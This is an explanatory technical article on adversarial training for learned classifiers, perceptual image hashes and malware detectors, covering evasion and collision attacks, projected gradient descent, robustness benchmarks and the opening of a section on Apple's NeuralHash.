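# Adversarial training as a defence for learned classifiers and perceptual hashes

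## Evasion, collisions and the adversarial training loop

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. The developer generates inputs that fool the current model, trains the model on them with the correct labels, and then repeats the process against the updated model. It matters when someone gains from the model's mistakes, as a spammer does when a filter lets a message through.

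Developers apply adversarial training to two kinds of system. A learned classifier is a function, fitted to labelled examples, that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" and "not spam". A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image so that similar-looking images get the same or nearby codes. Platforms keep lists of the hashes of known images, such as child sexual abuse material or copyrighted photographs, and compare the hash of every upload with the list. Cryptographic hashes would not work for this because the smallest edit to a file produces a completely different code.

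### From network outputs to bits

Many recent perceptual hashes use a neural network. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual construction. The network turns the image into a list of real numbers, called its features. A fixed matrix then converts the features into one real number per bit, and a step function turns positive numbers into 1 and negative numbers into 0. Each bit therefore records which side of a dividing plane the image's features lie on.

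A toy hash with four bits is enough to see what follows from this.

| Image | Four real outputs | Hash | Bits that differ from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference photograph | 0.90, −0.40, 0.05, −0.70 | 1010 | 0 |
| Compressed copy | 0.80, −0.50, −0.02, −0.60 | 1000 | 1 |
| Unrelated photograph | −0.60, 0.30, −0.80, −0.20 | 0100 | 3 |

The number of differing bits is the Hamming distance. Compression changed the outputs only slightly, but the third was close enough to zero that its bit flipped. A system that required identical hashes would miss the copy, so real systems use a match threshold, the largest Hamming distance at which two hashes still count as a match. With a threshold of 1, the copy matches the reference but the unrelated photograph does not.

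Four bits are too few in practice. Of the 16 possible codes, five lie within distance 1 of any given code, so almost a third of randomly chosen codes would match by luck. Apple's NeuralHash uses 96 bits and Facebook's PDQ uses 256 (Yang, Liu and colleagues, *CERTPHASH*). Longer hashes still need a threshold chosen by experiment. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020), in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, set each hash function's threshold at the distance where the nearest stored image was the true original with 99% precision.

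PDQ and Microsoft's PhotoDNA use hand-chosen image operations rather than a neural network. Adversarial training works by adjusting weights, so the only perceptual hashes it applies to are learned ones.

### Two ways to fail

Yang and colleagues define a match between images x and x′ as D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ Δ, where f(x) is the hash of image x, D is the distance between two hashes and Δ is the match threshold. Some papers measure similarity instead of distance, which reverses the inequality but makes no substantive difference.

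An evasion attack changes an input so that the model no longer detects or matches it. For a hash, the attacker adds a change δ to a listed image x and succeeds when D(f(x), f(x + δ)) > Δ. A collision attack changes an input so that its hash matches that of an unrelated input. The attacker starts from an image z with D(f(x), f(z)) > Δ and succeeds when D(f(x), f(z + δ)) ≤ Δ.

In the toy hash, evasion means flipping two bits of the reference photograph. The third and second bits need the smallest changes, because their outputs have to move by only a little over 0.05 and 0.40 to cross zero, or 0.45 in total. For a collision, the unrelated photograph has to match the reference on two of the three bits where they differ, which takes a total change of at least about 0.90. If the threshold is raised to 2, evasion takes three flips and a total change of 1.15, while a collision takes one flip and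 a change of 0.30. These sums are only a rough guide to difficulty, because an attacker controls pixels and cannot set the outputs directly. Moving the threshold makes one attack harder and the other easier, so a defender who wants both to be hard has to change the hash itself.

Attackers have an obvious motive for evasion and several possible motives for causing collisions. Yang and colleagues mention flooding a scanning system with false alarms, getting legitimate content blocked, and getting a banned image past a system that keeps a list of approved images. Struppek and colleagues add that attackers could use collisions to frame innocent users.

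A natural collision is a pair of unrelated, unmodified inputs whose hashes match without any action by an attacker. An ideal 96-bit hash should produce an exact one only after about 2^48 (280 trillion) images. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) reports several in the 96-bit NeuralHash after about 2^16 (65,536) photographs of faces. It describes them as the first exact natural collisions found in that hash, though Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) had already reported two pairs from ImageNet, a large public image collection. Natural collisions are part of a system's ordinary error rate, and an evaluation has to count them separately from collisions that an attacker forces.

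### A hash has no correct value

Yang and colleagues point out that the hash of any one image can be an arbitrary value, and that only the relations between hashes determine whether the system works. For example, flipping every bit of every code in the toy hash, so that 1010 becomes 0101, leaves all the distances and matches unchanged. By contrast, swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" in a classifier's output makes every answer about cats and dogs wrong.

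Adversarial training is more complicated for a perceptual hash than for a classifier. The method needs a correct output for each altered image. A classifier's developer can use the original image's label, since a slightly altered picture of a panda is still a picture of a panda. With a hash, the developer has to specify that the altered image's hash should stay near the original's and away from the hashes of unrelated images. Meeting one of these requirements makes the other harder to meet. A function that gives every image the code 0000 resists evasion perfectly but is useless, because every image collides with every other. Training only against evasion moves the hash some way towards this failure.

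### Budgets, access and measures of success

Evasion is trivial if changes are unlimited, because the attacker can simply submit a different picture. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker is allowed, usually written ε and measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. A colour image 360 pixels square holds 388,800 numbers, and changing each by 8/255 of the full brightness range, which the eye easily overlooks, gives an ℓ2 norm of about 19.6.

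The budget approximates a vaguer requirement, that the input should still look the same to a person. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input with a small, well-crafted change that makes the network get it wrong. A norm is a convenient proxy for visual similarity, but a poor one for rotation or cropping, which alter nearly every pixel and leave the content easily recognisable.

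An attacker's access matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which measure how much each output changes when each pixel changes. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. In the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, a black-box evader relies on query access, which means submitting inputs and receiving labels or confidence scores. Some attackers have less access than this and craft the input on a substitute model, hoping that it will work on the real one.

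In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked eight learned hashes that had no added defence. On average, 98.6% of white-box attacks succeeded, compared with 20.6% of black-box attacks. The lower figure is reassuring only while the weights stay secret, and attackers may be able to extract them from a hash that runs on users' own devices, as Struppek and colleagues did with NeuralHash on a Mac.

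An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works. Sun and colleagues, for example, assume a white-box attacker who knows the hash, the threshold and the defence. Attacks that predate a defence were not designed to beat it, so its score against them is little evidence of how well it would withstand an adaptive attack.

Most results are one of three rates. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that the model handles correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still handles correctly under a stated attack and budget. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that change the model's decision as intended. If a system recognises 90% of clean copies and an attack defeats a fifth of those, the attack success rate is 20% and robust accuracy is 72%. Robust accuracy and the attack success rate cover only the attacks that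 were run. Certified robustness also covers untested attacks, because it is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter the decision.

### The loop

Adversarial training turns the attacker's search into a source of training data:

1. Attack the current model within the chosen budget.
2. Give each resulting input its correct label or, for a hash, its correct relations to other images.
3. Update the model's weights on these inputs, usually mixed with clean ones.
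4. Return to the first step, because the old attacks were fitted to weights that no longer exist.

Yang and colleagues write the classifier version as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label of x, and D for the size of the error. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. The model's robustness depends on how well the developer solves the inner problem, because a weak search produces easy examples and the model learns to withstand only weak attacks. A thorough search takes a lot of computation, since the developer has to repeat it throughout training. According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), this made the earliest version of the method impractical. Later work mostly approximates the maximum with a limited number of gradient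 steps, and projected gradient descent is the standard procedure.

A simple example of the loop starts with a detector that takes two-coordinate inputs, applies weights (2, −1), and flags any input whose weighted sum is above zero. It detects the harmful input x = (0.3, 0.4), which scores 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.2. If an attacker can change each coordinate by at most 0.1, the most damaging change lowers the first and raises the second by that amount. The result, (0.2, 0.5), scores −0.1 and evades detection.

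The developer labels that point harmful and applies a simple learning rule that adds a missed harmful input to the weights, which become (2.2, −0.5). Now x scores 0.46, and the lowest score an attacker can reach by changing each coordinate by up to 0.1 is 0.19, so the attack fails. If changes of up to 0.2 are allowed, however, the attacker can reach (0.1, 0.6), which scores −0.08. The classifier withstands changes to each coordinate only up to a limit, which equals the clean score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. Training raised this limit from 0.2/3, or about 0.07, to 0.46/2.7, or about 0.17.

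The update also caused a false positive. The original detector gave a harmless input at (0.1, 0.4) a score of −0.2 and let it pass, but the new one scores it 0.02 and flags it. So the developer has to train on harmless inputs too, subtracting each wrongly flagged one from the weights, and the loop continues.

| Update | Weights | Harmful x, clean | Harmful x, worst within 0.1 | Harmless input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
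| Start | (2, −1) | 0.20 | −0.10 (missed) | −0.20 |
| Add (0.2, 0.5) | (2.2, −0.5) | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.02 (false alarm) |
| Subtract (0.1, 0.4) | (2.1, −0.9) | 0.27 | −0.03 (missed) | −0.15 |
| Add (0.2, 0.5) | (2.3, −0.4) | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.07 (false alarm) |
| Subtract (0.1, 0.4) | (2.2, −0.8) | 0.34 | 0.04 | −0.10 |

After four updates, the detector handles both inputs correctly at a budget of 0.1. No amount of training could achieve this at 0.2, because the harmless input lies within 0.2 of x, and a detector that flagged everything in that range would flag it too. The budget must therefore be small enough that every input within it has the same correct label.

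The last row is also a small example of certified robustness. A linear detector's worst score is exactly its clean score minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, so the 0.04 covers every possible attack within 0.1. Deep networks have no such short formula, and training one against attacks usually produces test results but no proof. The linear case is still relevant to real systems. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* notes that linear classifiers share the weakness often blamed on deep networks, and Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple’s NeuralHash*, found that hash to be approximately linear.

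### Where the ideas came from

The loop predates the deep networks that made it well known. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game: the first filter is built on the assumption that nobody has tampered with the data, the spammer finds the best response to that filter, the filter is adapted to the response, and so on. The paper set the spammer's budget in economic terms, with each added word costing one unit and a delivered message earning 20, so the spammer would add at most 20 words.

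They tested this on a collection with 481 spam messages. A standard filter missed 94 of them, and missed all 481 once the simulated spammer padded them with innocent words. A filter that calculated which original messages the spammer could have disguised in this way missed 93 and flagged none of the 2,412 legitimate messages. This result somewhat overstates the strength of the defence, because the filter was given the spammer's exact costs and strategy. When the spammer could swap words for synonyms instead, the adapted filter still missed 164.

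Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, and the filter's performance swung between two values instead of improving steadily. After the spammer abused certain words in one round, the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail, so the spammer dropped them in the next. The filter then counted those words as innocent again, which made them useful to the spammer once more.

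In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected that no real attacker knows a filter perfectly. They studied how an attacker could learn enough about a linear classifier to defeat it, an early form of the black-box problem.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every image they tried, on several networks, they found a barely visible change that made the network misclassify it. Random noise was much less effective. Networks still correctly classified about half of the handwritten digits under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but none of the digits with far smaller, optimised changes. The altered images also fooled other models. In tests on digits, examples made for one model fooled another in 2% to 87% of cases, depending on the pair, so keeping the weights secret gives only partial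 protection.

Szegedy and colleagues also tried the training loop. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with fresh ones, and mixed the pool into the training data. The retrained network's error on clean test digits was below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a similar network with ordinary regularisation. This improvement appeared only when they also attacked the network's internal layers. They did not report the retrained network's robust accuracy.

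Collision attacks on image hashes came later. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer, then at Facebook, looked for a small change r that gives image x the same hash as an unrelated image y, so that h(x + r) = h(y). With white-box access, they succeeded in 94% to 100% of attempts on nine 256-bit hashes, both learned and hand-built. Natural collisions were rare in the same hashes, at most 0.2%, so a low rate of accidental matches does not show that a hash resists deliberate ones. They recommended keeping the algorithm and its training data secret, or combining a learned hash with a hand-built one, since collisions rarely carried over between the two. They did not propose retraining the hash on the collisions.

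## Image classifiers and malware detectors

Most of the evidence on adversarial training comes from two public image collections. CIFAR-10 has colour pictures, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck". ImageNet has 1,000 classes and larger photographs, which researchers usually resize to 224 pixels square. In the standard tests, the attacker has white-box access and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet, so each colour value can change by at most 8 or 4 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

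### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form that most later work uses. Their objective is the minimum over a maximum from the previous section, with the error measured by a loss L that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. If the inner maximum is close to zero for some image, no change within the budget can fool the network on that image. They approximate the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), and one round of training goes as follows:

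1. Take a batch of images and add a random change within the budget to each.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every colour value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Project back into the budget: any value that is now more than ε from its original returns to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have run K times.
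5. Update the weights on the resulting images with their original labels, and go on to the next batch.

On CIFAR-10 they used K = 7 steps of size α = 2 and let each colour value change by at most ε = 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. Suppose a colour value starts 5 above its original and the gradient keeps pushing it up. The first step moves it to 7 above. The second would take it to 9, but the projection holds it at 8. Seven steps of 2 cover 14, almost the whole range from −8 to +8, so the random start does little to restrict where the attack can finish.

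Step 5 treats the attacked images as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which images are worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because it shows that the gradient computed at the worst input can be used to lower the worst-case loss. Neural networks are not smooth in the required sense, and PGD finds the worst input only approximately, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

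Madry et al. also checked whether PGD comes close to the maximum loss within the perturbation budget. For several images, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points within that budget. The runs ended in many different places but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network trained to resist PGD will resist any other attack that uses only gradients. They acknowledged that restarts cannot rule out a rare point with a much higher loss.

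Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training. With K = 10, each weight update takes eleven forward and backward passes, ten for the attack and one for the training, where ordinary training takes one. The true ratio is slightly lower because the attack passes need gradients only for the pixels, not the weights. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) counts the operations for a common variant of the method. An ordinary update takes as much computation as three forward passes, and an adversarial update takes as much as 27, which is nine times the ordinary amount.

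Adversarial training also needs a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training on the same task produced accurate classifiers.

### Models that only look robust

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had proposed an attack that needs much less computation, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. It works well when the loss is close to linear within the budget. However, training against it can make the loss curve sharply around the training images. The single step then produces a harmless change, which lowers the training loss, while other changes within the budget still cause errors.

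In a hypothetical example, a detector flags any input that scores above zero, and the attacker can raise or lower one number by up to 0.10.

| Change to the input | −0.10 | 0 | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's score | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.02 |

At the unmodified input the score rises to the right, so the one-step attack moves left by the full 0.10, reaches a score of 0.12 and fails. At +0.03 the score falls to the right, so a PGD run that happens to start there moves right and soon reaches a score of −0.10, which evades the detector. A test that used only the one-step attack would have recorded this input as safe.

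Mądry and colleagues saw this in real networks. At large budgets, networks trained on one-step attacks learned to handle the narrow set of images those attacks produce, but they had no resistance to PGD and did badly on clean images. At small budgets, the one-step attack was a reasonable substitute for PGD. Mądry and colleagues also point out that an earlier reported accuracy of 70% at a budget of 0.7, on images whose values run from 0 to 1, cannot be right. An attacker who can move each value by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square, and the classifier can then only guess. The earlier researchers had tested their network only with the one-step attack.

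Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack to make such mistakes rarer. It is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The set includes improved versions of PGD and one attack that uses no gradients, so a curved loss surface cannot misdirect it. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The conjecture about gradient attacks has held up fairly well for networks trained with PGD. Bartoldson and colleagues note that accuracy under AutoAttack is usually only about 1% lower than under 40 steps of PGD.

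RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores defences with AutoAttack and also records the results of any known stronger attacks. These additional results are necessary because AutoAttack does not adapt to the defence it tests. One entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to an adversarially trained network, which raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to that operation reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's AutoAttack score.

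Certified training, which a later section covers for perceptual hashes, aims for a proof instead of a test score.

### Results from 2017 to 2026

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training, its clean accuracy was 87.3% and its robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 45.8%, which they called "still far from satisfactory". Attackers without the weights did worse. Seven-step attacks reduced accuracy to 50.0% when crafted on the network itself, but to 64.2% when crafted on a separately trained copy. Attacks crafted on an ordinarily trained network reduced it only to 86.0%.

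By 2023, Peng and colleagues had reached 71.07% under AutoAttack, a harder test. Bartoldson and colleagues raised this to 73.71% a year later, and their network was still first on RobustBench in April 2026. The highest published figure is 74.97%, which Wu, Song and colleagues reported in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper. They measured it themselves, and the leaderboard's top position does not reflect it.

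| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% | PGD, 20 steps |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | AutoAttack |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% | AutoAttack |

Generated data accounts for a large part of the improvement. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and researchers now add tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic ones from image generators. When Wu and colleagues trained a network on the original images alone, it reached 56.85% robust accuracy under 40 steps of PGD and 77.16% clean accuracy. The same network trained with nine generated images for every original reached 73.77% robust accuracy and 94.40% clean accuracy.

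Enlarging a network and training it longer improves robustness more than doing either alone. Starting from a network with 71.31% robust accuracy, Wu and colleagues gained 0.9 points from a larger network and 1.2 points from training the original one three times as long. A larger network trained five times as long gained 3.7 points. Bartoldson and colleagues found that earlier researchers had used computation inefficiently by training networks too large for the amount of data. With the same amount of training computation as the previous best method, a network of 79 million parameters beat one of 267 million by about a point, reaching 71.59% robust and 93.11% clean accuracy.

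Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained ImageNet classifiers on one-step attacks in 2016, but the classifiers did not become resistant to attacks with several steps. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives the following figures under AutoAttack for recent networks trained on three-step PGD.

| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
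|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 44.5 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 86.6 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 197.8 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L (transformer) | 196.5 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Robust accuracy was measured on a sample of 1,000 images, so each figure has a margin of error of about three points, and the two largest networks are effectively tied. Those two have different architectures but almost the same number of parameters, which suggests that size matters more than design. But the ResNet's lower score is not due to size alone, because its training schedule was also shorter and simpler.

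### Lost accuracy and overfitting

Even the best robust networks lose some clean accuracy. Networks with ordinary training now classify almost every CIFAR-10 test image correctly, whereas the network with 74.97% robust accuracy misclassifies about one in 24. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models on seven datasets and found that adversarial training improved accuracy under both worst-case changes and random noise, but lowered clean accuracy and widened the gap between performance on training data and on new data.

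TRADES, a loss function that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets the developer tune this exchange. It splits the objective into two parts:

L(f(x), y) + β × max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first part rewards the correct label on the clean image. The second penalises any difference between the network's predictions for the clean and altered images, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. A larger β puts more weight on stability. Because the second part compares two outputs without using the label, a developer can write a similar term for a perceptual hash, which has no correct value.

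Raising β too far can reduce both clean and robust accuracy. When Wu and colleagues raised it from 2 to 6, their network's clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, as expected, but its robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and then fell to 70.69%. Earlier work on convolutional networks had found the highest robust accuracy at β = 5, so developers have to search for a good value for each architecture.

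Longer training can also reduce robustness. In *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how, late in training, accuracy on the training images keeps rising while robust accuracy on test images begins to fall. Researchers call this robust overfitting. The network is learning to withstand attacks on its training images in ways that no longer carry over to other images. A common precaution is to keep the version that did best on a separate set of images during training. Liu and colleagues instead average each epoch's weights with those of the previous epoch, giving the older weights more influence as training goes on, so that the boundary between classes changes less abruptly.

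Generated images reduce the problem because the network need not see the same picture hundreds of times. For the runs behind their scaling analysis, Bartoldson and colleagues produced enough images to show nearly all of them only once. Wu and colleagues simply used the last saved version of each network. A developer with a small, specialised dataset and no good generator for it cannot rely on generated images.

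### Changes outside the training budget

A network trained for one perturbation budget gives limited protection against larger ones. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. It got 98.8% of clean digits right and 89.3% under their strongest attack at that budget. It did as well or better at smaller budgets, but its accuracy dropped sharply at budgets slightly above 0.3.

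The two standard CIFAR-10 tests each allow changes that the other forbids, and researchers usually train a separate network for each. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, one test lets each value change by at most 8/255 (an ℓ∞ limit), and the other limits the ℓ2 norm of the whole change to 0.5. Under the ℓ2 limit, an attacker could change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times what the ℓ∞ limit permits. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255, which the ℓ∞ limit permits, gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit.

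The digit classifier at first seemed an exception because it resisted gradient-based ℓ2 attacks. Schott and colleagues (2018) later tested it with a wider range of attacks and found it highly susceptible to ℓ2 changes. Against attacks that alter only a few pixels, it was less robust than an undefended network.

### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more of the same could go. They trained CIFAR-10 networks of many sizes on synthetic datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted a formula to the losses. For perfect synthetic data it reduces to

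L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, a, b and E are constants that the fit determines. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains. Converted into accuracy, it puts the ceiling at about 90%. They estimate that getting there would take around 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors.

The computing estimate is very rough. The largest training run used in the fit took about 2.5 × 10^20 operations by the paper's formula, so the projection extends almost ten orders of magnitude past the data. It also assumes that nobody finds a better method.

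The study also provides separate evidence for the ceiling on accuracy under attack. Its best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images when they were attacked. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to label those 2,629 images. By the study's criteria, 727 were invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original class. For 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for example because the attack had produced a convincing picture of a different animal.

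If people could label all the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling in the formula. That assumption is generous, and the sample was only three colleagues. Even so, the study shows that the standard CIFAR-10 budget breaks a basic condition of adversarial training, that every input within the budget should have the same correct label. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% instead of 73.71%. The ceiling is specific to this budget and these very small pictures, and could be higher or lower for other datasets.

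### The exponential-misalignment argument

Invalid images explain only part of the shortfall, because people could still recognise 1,902 of the images that fooled the best network. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric reason for such errors. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images that the network would assign to that class with a probability above 0.9. They compare this set with the images in which a person would see the class.

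To estimate the size of the set for "cat", they start from images of pure random noise and follow the gradient until the network is 90% confident that it sees a cat. They then measure in how many directions the resulting images vary, using the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Each λ is the variance along one of D perpendicular directions. If the images vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. For CIFAR-10, the maximum ratio is 3,072. The ratio is about 10 for real photographs of a single class, but about 3,060 for the set for an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy.

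According to this argument, volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently classifies exponentially many images as cats that no person would. This set of supposed cats extends in nearly every direction and so passes close to almost every point, including any given photograph of a dog. A small change is then enough to make the network classify the dog as a cat, and training will not make the network robust unless it reduces the set's dimension to roughly that of the set of images people would call cats.

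Salvatore and colleagues predicted that more robust networks would have sets of lower dimension and that random noise images would lie further from those sets. Both predictions held in tests on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, though the most robust networks still had a dimension of about 250. For a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, such as deer (dimension 80), the procedure that starts from noise produced recognisable animals, but nearly all the other results looked like noise. ImageNet networks showed the same correlation.

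The correlation between low dimension and robustness is convincing, but it does not establish that robustness requires low dimension. None of the networks' developers tried to reduce the dimension, so the reduction could be a side effect of adversarial training rather than the cause of robustness. A direct test would reduce the dimension by some other means and measure whether robust accuracy rises.

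The measurements also partly reflect how easily a network is fooled, which is what they are supposed to explain. The procedure starts from noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny change is enough and the final images are still almost pure noise, so their measured dimension is bound to be high. The threshold of 0.9 also selects a more extreme set of images for a robust network than for an ordinary one, because robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% probability to test images that they classify correctly, while ordinary ones often give 95% or more.

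One of the 18 networks is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the claim. Its robust accuracy is 43.21%, not far below the 2017 result of Mądry and colleagues, yet its classes score between 1,397 and 3,016. A network can evidently be fairly robust even though its sets are enormous, so low dimension could at most be necessary for achieving the remaining robust accuracy.

The geometry does not settle the matter either. In a simplified model where each set is an ellipsoid in a random position, Salvatore and colleagues calculate that the squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rises to its maximum. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while a budget of 8/255 allows a change of at most 1.74. More fundamentally, robust accuracy depends only on images close to real photographs. A network could label any amount of noise as a cat and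 still have perfect robust accuracy, as long as that noise is further than ε from every photograph.

Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks classify images as people do. For every pair of the four ImageNet networks in the table above, they used an image generator to create pictures that the two networks confidently put in different classes, 1,008 in total. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. On pictures made to separate it from another network, each network agreed with an individual person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched that choice at least 85% of the time.

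Agreement near 50% is largely a result of the experiment's design. The two networks always disagree about such a picture, so whichever class a person picks, exactly one of them agrees, and the average over all four networks has to be 50%. The result shows that no network was clearly more human-like than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

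Current levels of robustness therefore do not give networks human-like categories. This is compatible with the argument of Salvatore and colleagues, who also find that the best current networks are far from human perception. It does not support their stronger claim that robustness requires human-like perception, though that remains a plausible hypothesis.

### Malware detectors

A learned malware detector reads a program's raw bytes, or a record of its behaviour, and classifies the program as malicious or harmless. The min-max objective still applies, but the set of allowed changes is different from the one used for images. On common PC processors, the byte 116 can encode "jump if equal" and the byte 117 "jump if not equal". Changing that 116 to 117 reverses the condition and may break the program, whereas a one-step change to a pixel value would be invisible. But an attacker can add a megabyte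 of unused data, and the program will run exactly as before.

An attacker can change malware in any way that leaves the program working, such as replacing instructions with equivalent ones, moving code to another part of the file, or adding unused content. A pixel budget cannot describe these changes, and they have no natural maximum size because the file does not need to look unaltered to a person. Gradients are also less useful, since the direction that would most reduce the detector's score rarely corresponds to an edit that keeps the program working. The attacker therefore has to search through permissible edits, and a defender who wants to train on the results has to repeat that search for many programs.

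In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas and colleagues (2023) made the search fast enough to use in training. Adding randomly altered programs to the training data did not stop the strongest attacks, but training on deliberately chosen alterations did help. In most cases, training on a lower-effort version of an attack made the detector more robust to the full version. In the best case, the success rate of one attack fell from 90% to 5%.

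Training the detector on some types of attack made it more robust to other types, but not in general. The finding is similar to the one for image norms, but its practical consequences are worse because researchers can limit every attacker in a test to one norm, whereas a malware author can use any edit that works, including ones the defender has never thought of.

In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied a commercial antivirus company's detector design, which classifies reports of what a program does when it runs. They trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, and restricted it to changes that a real program could make. After a few rounds of attack and retraining, the attack success rate fell to 0%. This result covers only the changes available to that attacker. The later section on the Go program KataGo describes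 a harder test, in which a new attacker is trained against the final version of a defence.

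## Apple's NeuralHash

Apple announced NeuralHash in August 2021 as part of a plan to find known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among photographs that users upload to iCloud. The user's phone would hash each photograph before upload and compare the result with an encrypted list of hashes from child safety organisations. This design puts the hash function on every phone, so anyone who extracts it has white-box access. Outsiders have therefore attacked NeuralHash with full knowledge of its weights, which is rare for a commercial perceptual hash. They have also run some tests on later versions.

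### From a photograph to 96 bits

The network has 1.8 million parameters, few enough to run on a phone. Bhatia and Meng identify it as a MobileNet, a compact type of convolutional network. It reduces a photograph to 128 features. A fixed random matrix then defines 96 hyperplanes that divide the feature space, one for each bit of the hash.

If the features of two images are θ degrees apart, a randomly oriented hyperplane has a θ/180 chance of separating them. The expected number of differing bits is then 96 × θ/180, and the chance that all 96 bits agree is (1 − θ/180)^96.

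| Angle between the features | Expected differing bits | Chance of identical hashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.5 | 59% |
| 5° | 2.7 | 7% |
| 36° | 19.2 | 1 in 2 billion |
| 90° | 48 | 1 in 8 × 10^28 |

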